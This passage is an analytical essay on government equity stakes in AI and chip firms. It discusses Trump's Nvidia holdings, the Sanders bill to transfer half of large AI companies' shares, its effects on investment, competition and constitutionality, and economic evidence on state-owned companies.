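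Trump's accounts held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, and the jump added between $1.3 million and $14.8 million, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock*. The White House replied that independent managers run the portfolio, that it mirrors broad stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can direct or influence the trades. An index-like portfolio would include Nvidia because it is one of the most valuable companies in the world. A CNBC analysis found 103 Nvidia trades in his accounts since his return to office but no evidence that he had directed them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's accounts traded up to $97.5 million in Nvidia shares*. But even if independent managers chose the shares, Trump knew, or could have known, that he owned them when he lobbied the board.

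On the day of the reinstatement, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" the government to have a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Semafor reported on 1 December that he was seriously considering the idea, though he hadn't raised it with Nvidia. The Business Times said it was unclear how the government would get the shares. The government had given Nvidia no grants comparable to the ones it converted into shares at Intel.

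Trump got what he wanted without a federal stake, as he had with the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The government also already had a financial interest in Nvidia's exports. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if it gave the government 25% of the revenue. Antena 3's *Trump ar fi deținut acțiuni Nvidia*, which summarizes a Washington Post analysis, reports that critics blamed the Commerce Department for failing to restrict Megaspeed.

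But personal holdings don't always predict what an official will do. A former official told the Post that Trump had asked Lutnick three times to restrict exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips, though restrictions would probably have lowered the value of the president's own shares. Lutnick reportedly resisted because he feared a trade war with China.

A federal stake would tie far more money to these decisions. With 5% of Nvidia, the government would have gained roughly $40 billion on the day Huang returned. It would also have owned part of the company while investigating what had happened to Nvidia's chips.

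### Safeguards

As a safeguard, the government made its Intel shares passive. This keeps officials out of the boardroom, but most of the favoritism that critics allege has taken place outside it. The arrangement also makes it harder for shareholders who oppose management to win votes, because the government must usually vote with Intel's board. Intel acknowledged in a filing that the government's holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

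An independent commission, like the one in the Sanders bill, would separate the people who manage the shares from the people who write safety rules, making it harder for a fund manager to ask a regulator for a favor. But the president would still appoint the heads of both the commission and the safety regulator, and Congress would still write the laws and decide how to spend the fund's money.

Voters would have a financial interest too. If a fund paid everyone $1,000 a year, a rule that cut the value of its shares by 5% would eventually cost each person about $50 a year. Many people would accept that for safer AI, but companies fighting the rule could still tell every voter that it was shrinking their check.

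Requiring officials to sell their shares would deal with personal conflicts of interest. Federal law already bars executive officials, including Lutnick, from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president. Ethics filings showed that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the government's purchase had sent the price sharply higher, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Nobody has alleged insider trading. Requiring presidents to sell such shares would be worthwhile even if the government owned no companies, but the government would still have its own financial interest in the companies it regulates.

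Disclosure would at least let outsiders look for favoritism. Fortune notes that no public securities filings exist for the government's stakes in private companies such as Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker. An unlisted AI developer could be just as hard to monitor unless Congress required the government to publish the terms of its stake and its dealings with the company.

Congress could also restrict how the government gets shares. Lawfare suggests barring agencies from using appropriated money to buy stakes, or from demanding shares in return for funding, unless a law specifically allows it. Congress could set similar limits on taking shares in return for regulatory approval. For AI companies, this last restriction may be the most useful safeguard, because a developer that needs an export license or permission to release a model has a strong reason to offer equity for it.

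In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former defense official wants rules against conflicts of interest and political patronage but would keep equity as a tool for securing military supplies. Lincicome wants Congress to make the government sell its stakes. A precedent is the bank and car-company rescues of 2008 and 2009, when the government bought shares under a program with an expiry date and later sold them. Selling would end the government's interest in the share price, but it would also defeat the purpose of a fund meant to pay Americans a share of AI profits for decades.

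## What a forced transfer of half the shares would do

The companies in the Trump administration's portfolio agreed to their deals, at least formally. The Sanders bill would take half of every large AI company whether or not its owners agreed. Opponents predict that this would discourage investment and weaken competition, and many think it would violate the Constitution.

### Whether a new company is worth funding

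Suppose it costs $1 billion to build an AI company that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $15 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The company's expected value is $1.5 billion, so investors expect to make $500 million. Under the bill they would keep half of a successful company, so their expected value would fall to $750 million. They would expect to lose $250 million, so they wouldn't fund it.

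A new company would need an expected value of at least twice its cost to attract investors. A company with the same odds of being worth $50 billion would still attract them. The bill would stop companies whose expected value is more than their cost but less than double it.

A tax on profits does less damage because the government shares the costs as well as the gains. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) cites the economist Dean Baker, who describes the corporate tax as a partnership in which companies can use their losses to reduce later tax. Under the bill, the Treasury would contribute nothing to a start-up's costs and then take half of the company, including the part that only repays investors.

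The same problem would return whenever a taxed company sold new shares. If a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the Treasury, sold $10 billion of shares to build a data center, it would also have to give the Treasury an equal number of new shares. The company would then be worth $210 billion, with $105 billion belonging to the Treasury, $10 billion to the new investors, and $95 billion to the other private owners, who had $100 billion before. The data center would have to add $20 billion to the company's value for the other private owners to break even.

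If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the Treasury would bear half the cost of repayment through its shares, and the data center would only have to add $10 billion to the company's value. The bill would therefore push AI companies toward debt, which makes them more likely to fail in a downturn. It would also make paying researchers in stock expensive, because a million dollars in shares would cost the other private owners twice as much as a million dollars in cash.

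The bill uses gross receipts only to decide which companies must hand over new shares, and the transfer takes none of their cash. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* misreads it as a tax on those receipts, and argues that the tax would take money that unprofitable developers need to reinvest. But R Street is right that the developers depend on outside money. It cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's operating losses in 2025 at 160%, presumably of revenue, and a company with losses like that has to keep raising capital.

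The bill would probably hurt late investors more than early ones. An early backer hopes to make many times the original investment, and could still profit after losing half the shares. Someone who bought OpenAI shares at the March valuation of $852 billion would gain 64% if the company reached $1.4 trillion. If the government took half the shares at that point, the investor would instead lose 18%. Late investors also supply most of the money for data centers.

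The U.S. Senate bill's rules on corporate structure could remove another source of capital. Under those rules, an AI company could not be "held by any entity" with a non-AI business. If "held" includes minority stakes, Microsoft would have to sell its shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to sell theirs in Anthropic.

The idea for the bill came from two law professors who concede part of this objection, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they expect their tax to reduce investment and public directors to delay some projects. They think these costs are smaller than the harm AI is already doing, and that enthusiasm for AI is strong enough to survive another tax. They also say they don't envision the government receiving a controlling interest, and Bearer-Friend told GW Today's *Ask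 a GW Expert* that they had never specified a rate. Sanders chose the 50% rate, and the investment objection depends heavily on it. At 5%, a new company's expected value would have to exceed its cost by only about 5%.

Existing shareholders would lose too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that they include retirement accounts and public pension funds, so ordinary savers would be affected. A saver with $10,000 in AI shares would lose about $5,000. The Center Square calculates from Sanders's figures that the payments would be $1,045 a year. If Congress appropriated them, someone with no shares would gain from the first check, but that saver would need almost five years to recover the loss.

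### A company just below $200 million in sales

The tax applies to the whole company as soon as its annual AI sales pass $200 million. A robot maker with sales of $190 million that is valued at 20 times its sales is worth $3.8 billion. If sales rise to $210 million, the company is worth $4.2 billion, but its owners keep half of that, or $2.1 billion, which is $1.7 billion less than before. Their stake won't be worth $3.8 billion again until sales reach $380 million.

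Owners who expect sales to grow far beyond the threshold will accept the loss of shares, having allowed for it when they first invested. If they expect slower growth, they would do better to turn customers away to stay under the threshold. They couldn't avoid the tax by splitting the company in two, because the bill counts sales across a corporate group. Since the threshold is based on sales rather than profit, it would be hardest on companies with high sales and thin margins, such as some hardware suppliers.

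A gradual rate would remove this cliff. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention exempting small companies and charging different rates for different activities. Congress could also start the rate near zero at $200 million in sales and raise it as sales grow, so that no company would lose half its value over one contract. The largest developers would still pay the full rate.

### A surprise levy and an expected one

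A levy wouldn't discourage investment if nobody foresaw it and everyone was certain it would never recur. Investors have already paid for today's models and data centers, and taking half the shares can't undo that. This is the appeal of a one-time tax and, for existing companies, the best reply to the objection that a transfer would discourage investment.

The Sanders bill would apply to companies that reach the threshold in the future as well as those that already meet it, and to every later issue of shares. Anyone funding an AI start-up after enactment would therefore expect the levy to reduce their stake.

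Existing companies might also expect a second levy, since Congress would have shown that it could impose one. If investors saw a 10% chance of losing half their shares again, they would value those shares about 5% lower. Investors in other industries might worry too. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the potential of such taxes goes "far beyond AI" and suggest that a 2% levy on all listed companies could create a trillion-dollar reparations fund.

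Repeating the tax would also change who controls the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want a one-time tax because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government a majority. If the Treasury received new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company every year, private owners would lose their majority in the fourteenth year.

Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the tax could drive AI companies abroad and would lower the valuations behind Sanders's revenue estimate. The bill makes it hard for existing companies to leave. It would still treat a company as American if its old shareholders kept more than half the stock after a move, or if managers still ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income stayed there. It makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their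 new home country.

The rules against moving can't stop a founder from starting abroad. The bill's definition covers "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI sales and doesn't mention nationality, but the Treasury would struggle to make a company in Paris or Shenzhen issue shares to it. The risk of losing companies to other countries is therefore greater for those not yet founded.

### One owner for all the competitors

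Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds shares in several competing companies. An investor who owns only company A gains when A cuts its prices and takes customers from B. An investor who owns equal parts of both gains on A but loses on B, and so would prefer that neither company cut its prices.

Regulators usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Four companies with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, modified this index to account for shared owners. For every pair of companies j and k, including each company paired with itself, the modified index adds:

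s(j) × s(k) × [sum over owners of c(j) × f(k)] ÷ [sum over owners of c(j) × f(j)]

Here s is a company's market share, c is an owner's share of control, and f is the same owner's share of profits. The fraction measures how much the people who control j care about k's profits compared with j's. It equals one when j and k are the same company and zero when they have no owner in common. The usual assumption is that control is proportional to shares, so c equals f.

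Suppose a fund owns half of each of the four companies, and a different founder owns the other half of each. For any two different companies, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because only the fund owns shares in both. The bottom is 0.25 for the fund plus 0.25 for the founder, or 0.5, so the fraction is one half. There are 12 pairings of different companies, counting each pair in both directions, and each adds 625 × ½, for a total of 3,750. This brings the score to 6,250.

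If thousands of small shareholders own the other half instead, each with shares in only one company, their squared holdings add almost nothing to the fund's 0.25 in the denominator. The fraction rises to about one and the score to about 10,000, the same as under monopoly.

| Owners of each of the four companies | Score |
|---|---|
| No shared owner | 2,500 |
| Fund with 5%, founder with 95% | 2,521 |
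| Fund with 50%, founder with 50% | 6,250 |
| Fund with 50%, many small shareholders | 10,000 |
| Fund with 5%, many small shareholders | 10,000 |
| Fund with 5% and no votes, founder or small shareholders with the rest | 2,500 |

The fifth row shows a known weakness of the formula. A fund with 5% of each company gets the same score as one with 50%, because the formula assumes that scattered shareholders have no influence. But managers can ignore a 5% shareholder much more easily than one with half the votes. The index is more believable for the Sanders bill, which would give the fund half the votes and as many directors as those votes can elect. It is still an upper estimate, because it assumes that owners want only profit, while the commission would also have to promote fair competition and worker welfare.

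The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that the fund would have even that much control. He told The Center Square, "Control will be maintained by the tech oligarchs." If he is right, the fund's share of control would be smaller than its share of the stock, and the true score would be lower than the table suggests.

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from airlines, whose largest shareholders include the same few fund managers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared American routes over time and estimated that shared owners had raised fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Critics dispute this because the study's index of common ownership also includes market shares, which depend partly on prices. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone,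 2022) attributed the relationship between the index and fares to market shares rather than ownership. O'Brien, who helped devise the index, worked on another study that found no effect on fares.

We can learn little from the airline dispute about a public fund with half the votes. Skeptics doubt that a fund manager with 5% or 10% of an airline, and no directors, could persuade it to charge more, but the commission would have directors in every boardroom. Its motives would also differ from a fund manager's, so the estimate of 3% to 7% doesn't apply either.

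American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* says common ownership is generally illegal, which overstates the law. Index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which the think tank cites, restricts the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors, and the commission could appoint different people to each board. The think tank makes a stronger argument about the bill's ban on using votes to coordinate competitors. All the fund's directors would have the same instructions, so a court would have trouble distinguishing coordination from directors independently doing their jobs.

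### If less competition is the aim

Some supporters of public ownership want AI companies to compete less. When Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill, he said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his office.

Common ownership could improve safety for the same reason that it could raise prices. Suppose a developer can skip two months of safety tests, release its model first and take $10 billion of business from its rivals, at an expected cost to itself of $1 billion from accidents. Its founder would skip the tests. A fund that owned half of every developer would gain nothing from moving business between them and would lose half of the $1 billion, so it would vote to finish the tests.

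But the bill may forbid the fund to use its votes this way. Its ban on coordination covers any use of votes that "has the effect of coordinating" competitors' conduct, and an agreement by four developers to delay their releases would probably qualify. The commission could argue that it was promoting public safety at each company separately. If Congress wanted the fund to slow the race, it would have to say so and accept the risk that the fund would use the same power to keep prices high.

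The fund would also have no votes at Chinese developers. R Street predicts that the bill would give China the lead, and notes that Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centers, which would make a $7 trillion fund hard to reach. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast could accept a much smaller fund in exchange for slowing it down, and would see the loss of investment as a benefit, provided that foreign developers didn't take over the work.

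### Whether government stakes protect large companies

OpenAI's offer is the best test of Bloomberg's claim that government stakes would help big companies keep out smaller ones. The offer would give the government a motive to favor the big companies, because the government would own part of the leading developers and none of the start-ups.

It is less clear what OpenAI wants in return. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), which carried the Financial Times report, said a stake could help secure good relations with the administration. Federal scrutiny had recently delayed model releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of Trump's advisers wanted much tighter regulation. Easier approval for its models would benefit OpenAI greatly even if it did nothing to hinder start-ups.

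Sam Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, according to an earlier CNBC report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). That was more than a year before the Sanders bill, so the bill can't have been his original reason, though it may have made him more eager. The Financial Times' sources described the talks as early and "conceptual", and the report doesn't show OpenAI asking for rules against smaller rivals.

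Polcz and Bearer-Friend are as suspicious of the offer as Bloomberg is, although they want far more public ownership. They say voluntary stakes would let AI companies bribe Trump to stall regulation, and they expect secret negotiations to produce shares without votes. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they call the voluntary approach a mistake. Their evidence is also mostly an inference from motive. The Financial Times' sources thought Congress might have to approve any deal, and that requirement would at least make the terms public.

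The Sanders bill would create much less of this favoritism. Once a start-up passed $200 million in sales, the Treasury would own half of it too and would have no financial reason to prefer the older company.

The bill could also protect large companies by encouraging start-ups to sell themselves. The owners of the $3.8 billion robot maker would lose about half its value if it crossed the threshold. A developer that had already paid the tax could offer them $3 billion in cash. The owners would get more than they could by growing, and the buyer would pay less than the business was worth. Antitrust regulators could block such purchases, but if they didn't, the tax would lead large developers to keep buying promising companies that might have competed with them.

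### Whether it is a tax or a taking

If the courts treated the levy as a taking of private property, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay shareholders the market value of the shares it took. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year, and paying it would defeat the purpose of the levy.

*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that calling the levy a tax doesn't change whether it is a taking. Otherwise, Congress could seize a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land. The post also relies on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court ruled that requiring a landlord to accept a small cable box on a roof was a taking. On this reading, the size of the seizure doesn't matter, and here the government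 openly wants control as well as money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that every tax takes property without compensation, and that governments have long accepted payment other than cash. Their main precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells. They add that the government wouldn't seize anyone's existing shares, only dilute them. They see fungibility as the biggest hurdle, since courts are more likely to accept a tax paid in something interchangeable, like money. They think listed shares may qualify but acknowledge that no court has tested this. The argument is weaker for a developer whose shares aren't publicly traded, and weaker still for control of a company, since money can't always replace that control.

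A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), weakens the oyster precedent. The Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. It said the Maryland case was different because wild oysters had belonged to the state. Nobody thinks that OpenAI's shares belonged to the government, although Sanders comes close to saying so when he claims that AI is a public resource. Defenders can still reply that the raisin program wasn't a tax, and that *Horne* concerned physical goods rather than new shares.

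Congress could improve its chances by letting companies pay the shares' value in cash, or by taking non-voting shares. Either change would make the levy look more like a tax. The bill does neither because Sanders wants the shares to carry voting rights.

### The limits on direct taxes

Even if the levy is a tax, it may be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it is an income tax. California has about 12% of the population, so Californians would have to pay 12% of the levy, however many AI companies the state had. People in a state with no AI companies would have to pay their share too, so a tax on AI companies could not sensibly be divided this way.

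The bill avoids the requirement by calling the levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which only has to be uniform across the country. But the bill measures the tax by a company's shares, not by how much AI business the company does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that although courts might classify it as an excise, its economic effect resembles that of a property tax. Since 1895, the Court has counted taxes on personal property as direct. But in 1911 it upheld a tax on corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation, so the way Congress measures a tax doesn't always determine what kind of tax it is.

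In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a one-time tax on Americans with large holdings in certain foreign companies, based on profits the companies had earned but not paid out. The majority treated the profits as the shareholders' income and declined to rule on taxes on wealth or on rising share prices. Four justices, in two separate opinions, said that Congress can't tax gains as income until someone has realized them. The Sanders levy doesn't depend on income, so *Moore* gives it little direct support, and the two opinions suggest that several justices would be wary of it.

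The tax scholar Ari Glogower thinks the Court should read the limit narrowly. He argues that the founders never meant it to obstruct the taxing power, and that a broad reading protects the rich by letting courts strike down a tax because of its label (Glogower 2024). Under his reading, the levy would have a good chance of surviving this challenge, but it would still have to survive one under the Fifth Amendment.

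### If a president acted without Congress

In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he defies Congress.

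The case is no obstacle to the Sanders bill, which would itself be an act of Congress, but it would seriously hinder a president who ordered AI companies to hand over half their shares without a statute that allowed it.

A donation like OpenAI's would be easier to defend under *Youngstown* and the Fifth Amendment, because the company would have agreed to it. The Volokh Conspiracy post calls stakes that Trump obtains through pressure and subsidies "less obviously unconstitutional" than the Sanders plan, though it says they are open to other legal objections. Current law therefore gives a president a reason to bargain for shares company by company, where favoritism is hardest to prevent, instead of asking Congress for a uniform tax.

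## How state-owned companies perform

AI companies could get worse under government ownership even if the government acquired its shares lawfully and without frightening investors. Bloomberg predicts that political goals would displace profit, managers would avoid risk and taxpayers would pay for bailouts. Economists have studied these claims for decades, mostly in airlines, steel and banking.

### Jobs and votes

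Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, argued in 1994 that state companies waste money because politicians want them to. Air France and Olympic Airways had far too many staff. The Italian state steel company ILVA had a plant near Naples that paid workers but produced nothing. American city agencies typically employed 20% to 30% more people than private contractors needed for the same work. Politicians knew about the waste and tolerated it because the workers supported them, so better information wouldn't have ended it.

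In the paper's model, a politician wants a company to keep L workers it doesn't need, at a wage of w each. Private investors own a fraction α of the company, the government owns the rest, and the government may pay the company a subsidy t. The net cost to the government is:

T = αt + (1 − α)wL

If managers control hiring, they will refuse to hire unneeded workers unless the subsidy at least covers the wages. When the subsidy t equals the wages wL, the formula gives a cost of wL whatever fraction the government owns. If the government controls hiring, it doesn't need to offer a subsidy and pays only its share of the wages, (1 − α)wL. For $100 million of unneeded payroll, the costs are as follows.

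| Government's position | Who controls layoffs | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| No shares | Managers | At least $100 million |
| 5% stake, no votes | Managers | At least $100 million |
| 50% stake with control | Government | $50 million |
| 100% ownership | Government | $100 million |
| Golden share with a veto over layoffs | Government | Nothing |

Political favors cost a government less when it controls a company but private shareholders bear part of the losses. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that selling the rights to a company's profits while politicians keep control makes the company less efficient. The Sanders bill would put AI companies in much the same position, with a public commission holding half the votes and private owners bearing half the losses. The Trump administration's veto at U.S. Steel is a purer case, since other shareholders bear the whole cost of keeping the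 unprofitable Illinois plant open.

A non-voting government stake does no harm in the basic version of this model, because managers still control hiring. In another version, politicians are reluctant to subsidize profitable companies, so a profitable company keeps fewer unneeded workers when its private owners have a larger share of the profits. A 5% government stake would barely reduce that share.

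Sanders would object to calling the jobs "unneeded". He wants commissioners to be able to stop decisions that cause widespread job losses. In the model, the extra workers produce nothing of value to anyone but the politician and themselves. If sudden mass layoffs would also harm other people, delaying some of them could be worth the cost.

### Losses that the state covers

Bloomberg's bailout warning describes a soft budget constraint, a company's expectation that the state will cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea from his study of socialist economies. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares it with other commitment problems, in which a threat fails because nobody believes it.

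Suppose an AI company has spent $10 billion on a half-built data center and needs another $4 billion to finish it. Demand has fallen, so the finished center would be worth only $3 billion. A private lender would refuse to fund the rest. A government might value saving jobs and avoiding embarrassment at another $2 billion, and pay. Managers who expect the government to pay have less reason to ask at the start whether the center will be profitable.

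Bloomberg also expects companies with public money to avoid risk, which seems to contradict the picture of reckless building. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) explains how both can happen. A funder that cannot stop failing projects will rely on officials to screen proposals in advance. The officials reject some promising ideas and delay others, and they do more damage when less is known beforehand about which ideas will work. This is a serious objection to state control of AI research, because developers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

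Governments can spend huge sums covering the losses of state-owned companies. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) reports that Mexico's state companies produced 14% of GDP in 1982 and received net transfers and subsidies equal to 12.7% of GDP. By June 1992, the government had privatized 361 of its roughly 1,200 companies and almost eliminated the need for subsidies.

Spreading shares widely can also create pressure for a government bailout. West Germany sold shares in Volkswagen and the company VEBA to small investors in the 1960s, and when prices fell it had to bail many of them out. Bloomberg wants AI profits to spread through the stock market, and OpenAI's proposed fund would give every citizen a stake. Under either approach, millions of voters could demand help after a crash, even if the government had no voting rights in the companies.

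Politics also affects how governments treat failing companies they don't own. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) examines large private banks in 21 emerging markets. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its license before an election than after one. An AI developer whose models ran hospitals and payment systems would have a strong claim to a rescue, whether or not the state owned it.

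### When public ownership works better

Bloomberg's case holds only if private owners do better than the state, which, according to economic theory, depends on the service. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. The choice matters only because no contract can cover everything, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

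In their model, the manager of a facility such as a prison can make two kinds of effort. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Effort i goes into improvements, which are worth β(i) after their costs. Society wants each to continue until one more dollar of effort brings only one dollar of net benefit:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

Here c′(e) means the extra saving from one more dollar of effort, and the other terms work the same way. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and so ignores the lost quality. But the owner has to negotiate with the government to get paid for an improvement, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally:

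c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. A public manager needs approval for either change, so the damage to quality enters the negotiation. But the government can replace the manager and still use part of the idea. If λ is the fraction of an idea's value that depends on keeping the manager, the conditions become:

(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

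The public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and innovating. Whether public or private ownership is better depends on how much damage the cost cutting does and how much there is to invent.

Suppose that, in millions of dollars, cost cutting saves 20√e, improvements are worth either 20√i or 40√i, and λ is one half. The table shows the benefit to society minus the cost of the effort.

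| Damage per dollar saved | Value of improvements | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20√i | $135 million | $72 million |
| 80 cents | 20√i | $15 million | $46 million |
| 80 cents | 40√i | $240 million | $177 million |

When each dollar saved does 80 cents of damage, the private owner spends $100 million of effort to save $200 million, and quality falls by $160 million. Society loses $60 million on the cost cutting, so public ownership is better unless private innovation makes up for the loss, as it does in the last row. If λ were one, public ownership would be better in the last row too, with $303 million compared to $240 million under private ownership.

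A detailed contract with a private prison can still leave much unspecified. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, which a government could write into a contract, but the standard on force mostly required guards to use it as a last resort. In a comparison of three Tennessee prisons, the private one reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while the two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and the state rated the quality of all three as very high. Hart and colleagues treat the numbers as suggestive.

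### Innovation and safety in AI

The model developed by Hart and colleagues supports strong arguments both for and against government ownership of AI. AI systems improve quickly and the improvements are valuable, which favors private ownership. This argument is stronger for AI than for prisons, because an AI developer can sell an improvement to millions of customers without bargaining with a government. Hart and colleagues find that private supply is ideal if customers can judge quality and sellers compete perfectly.

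Safety is an argument for public ownership because customers don't bear most of the harm from an accident and can't easily judge the risk. A law can require a developer to run particular tests before releasing a model, but it can't easily specify how hard the staff must look for dangerous behavior that nobody has anticipated. Regulation can be treated as another incomplete contract, according to the paper, so a regulated private developer would still have an incentive to save money on anything the rules didn't cover.

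The model also assumes that the harm from cutting a cost never exceeds the savings, but a developer that saved $10 million by skipping tests might cause an accident costing billions. Dropping that assumption strengthens the case for public control.

The paper favors private companies for making weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon should perform and innovation matters a great deal. It favors public control of the armed forces and nuclear weapons, because a government can fire a general it suspects of treason but might have to wait for a private owner to clearly breach a contract, when it could be too late to act. People who see frontier AI as a product with testable performance will apply the argument about weapons makers, while those who fear that a developer could threaten the state will apply the argument about armies. A government could also combine the two approaches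 by letting private companies design models while it controlled the use of the most dangerous ones.

The argument concerns who makes the decisions a contract leaves open. A 5% non-voting stake would leave those decisions with the company, so by this reasoning it would neither make AI safer nor discourage innovation.

The calculation also changes if the government is dishonest. Hart and colleagues show that a politician who takes bribes may privatize too much, because a private owner can offer a larger bribe than a public manager who might be replaced. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs will privatize too little. Bloomberg's warning about cronyism covers both kinds of politician, but only the second kind is clearly a reason to prefer private ownership.

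Public control doesn't guarantee safety. Shleifer and Vishny observe that state companies in Russia, Romania and East Germany were often among the worst polluters, although economists expected public owners to care about harm to people outside the company. A government rushing to beat China could neglect AI safety in the same way.

### The privatization record

The broadest evidence comes from governments that sold their companies. Britain's state companies produced more than 10% of national output when Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979 and almost none by 1997. Governments in more than 100 countries adopted similar policies. Megginson and Netter reviewed the research and concluded that privatized companies became more efficient and more profitable in most settings.

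This evidence supports Bloomberg's objection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. Governments choose which companies to sell, and they may sell the most promising ones first. They also often open the market to competition at about the same time. Hart and colleagues warn against confusing privatization with competition, since state companies can compete with each other and a private company can be a monopoly.

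How a government sells its companies also matters. Several former communist countries gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, and the results varied widely. Megginson and Netter write that people in Russia and elsewhere came to see the programs as robbery by the old elite and new oligarchs, and that this view was largely correct.

Profit is also an incomplete measure of success here. A private prison that hired fewer guards would look more efficient in its accounts even if violence rose. The privatization studies are good evidence that a state-controlled AI company would waste money, but much weaker evidence about whether it would be more careful.

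### State banks in election years

Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, found more direct evidence that politicians use the companies they control. He tracked the ten largest banks in most of 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, counting a bank as government-owned if the state controlled at least 20% of it. Because state and private banks differ in many ways, he compared how each group's lending changed in election years. This removed any difference that was also present in other years and anything that affected all of a country's banks.

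Dinç found that state banks in emerging markets increased their lending in election years relative to private banks. At each election, the increase per state bank was about 11% of its total loans, or 0.5% of the median country's annual output. He didn't find the same pattern in developed economies, so the result is less relevant to the United States. He had only the banks' balance sheets, so he couldn't see which borrowers got the extra loans.

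Before local elections in Turkey, state banks expanded credit in provinces allied with the government and cut it in opposition provinces, according to an article published by the London School of Economics. The effects peaked in the election quarter or the one before it, then quickly disappeared.

Dinç's 20% threshold is well below the stake in the Sanders bill and well above OpenAI's proposed 5%. His study measures the effects of government stakes large enough to influence a company, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a small, non-voting stake.

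### General Motors, Equinor and Temasek

The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors during the rescue of 2008 and 2009 and became its controlling shareholder. Huddleston and DeHaven note that government ownership exposed GM to political lobbying over its plans to close dealerships and plants. The government sold its last shares in December 2013. It had recovered about $39 billion, a loss of more than $10 billion.

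The government could have waited for a higher GM share price, but it had bought the shares to prevent a collapse and had always planned to sell them. GM's managers also wanted the government to sell, partly because federal pay limits made it harder to recruit executives.

The loss is weak evidence of how well the government ran GM, which was bankrupt when the government took control and profitable when it left. Much of the loss was the cost of saving the company. The paper gain on Intel likewise doesn't show that the government is a good owner. Judging government ownership by GM's results would require knowing how the company would have done with the same money and a different shareholder.

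Some governments have owned successful companies for decades. The Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, whose remaining shares trade on the stock market. Singapore's finance ministry owns Temasek, an investment company with large holdings in Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS. Both countries leave commercial decisions mostly to managers. Under Shleifer and Vishny's model, this arrangement should work because it keeps control away from politicians, even though the state collects much of the profit.

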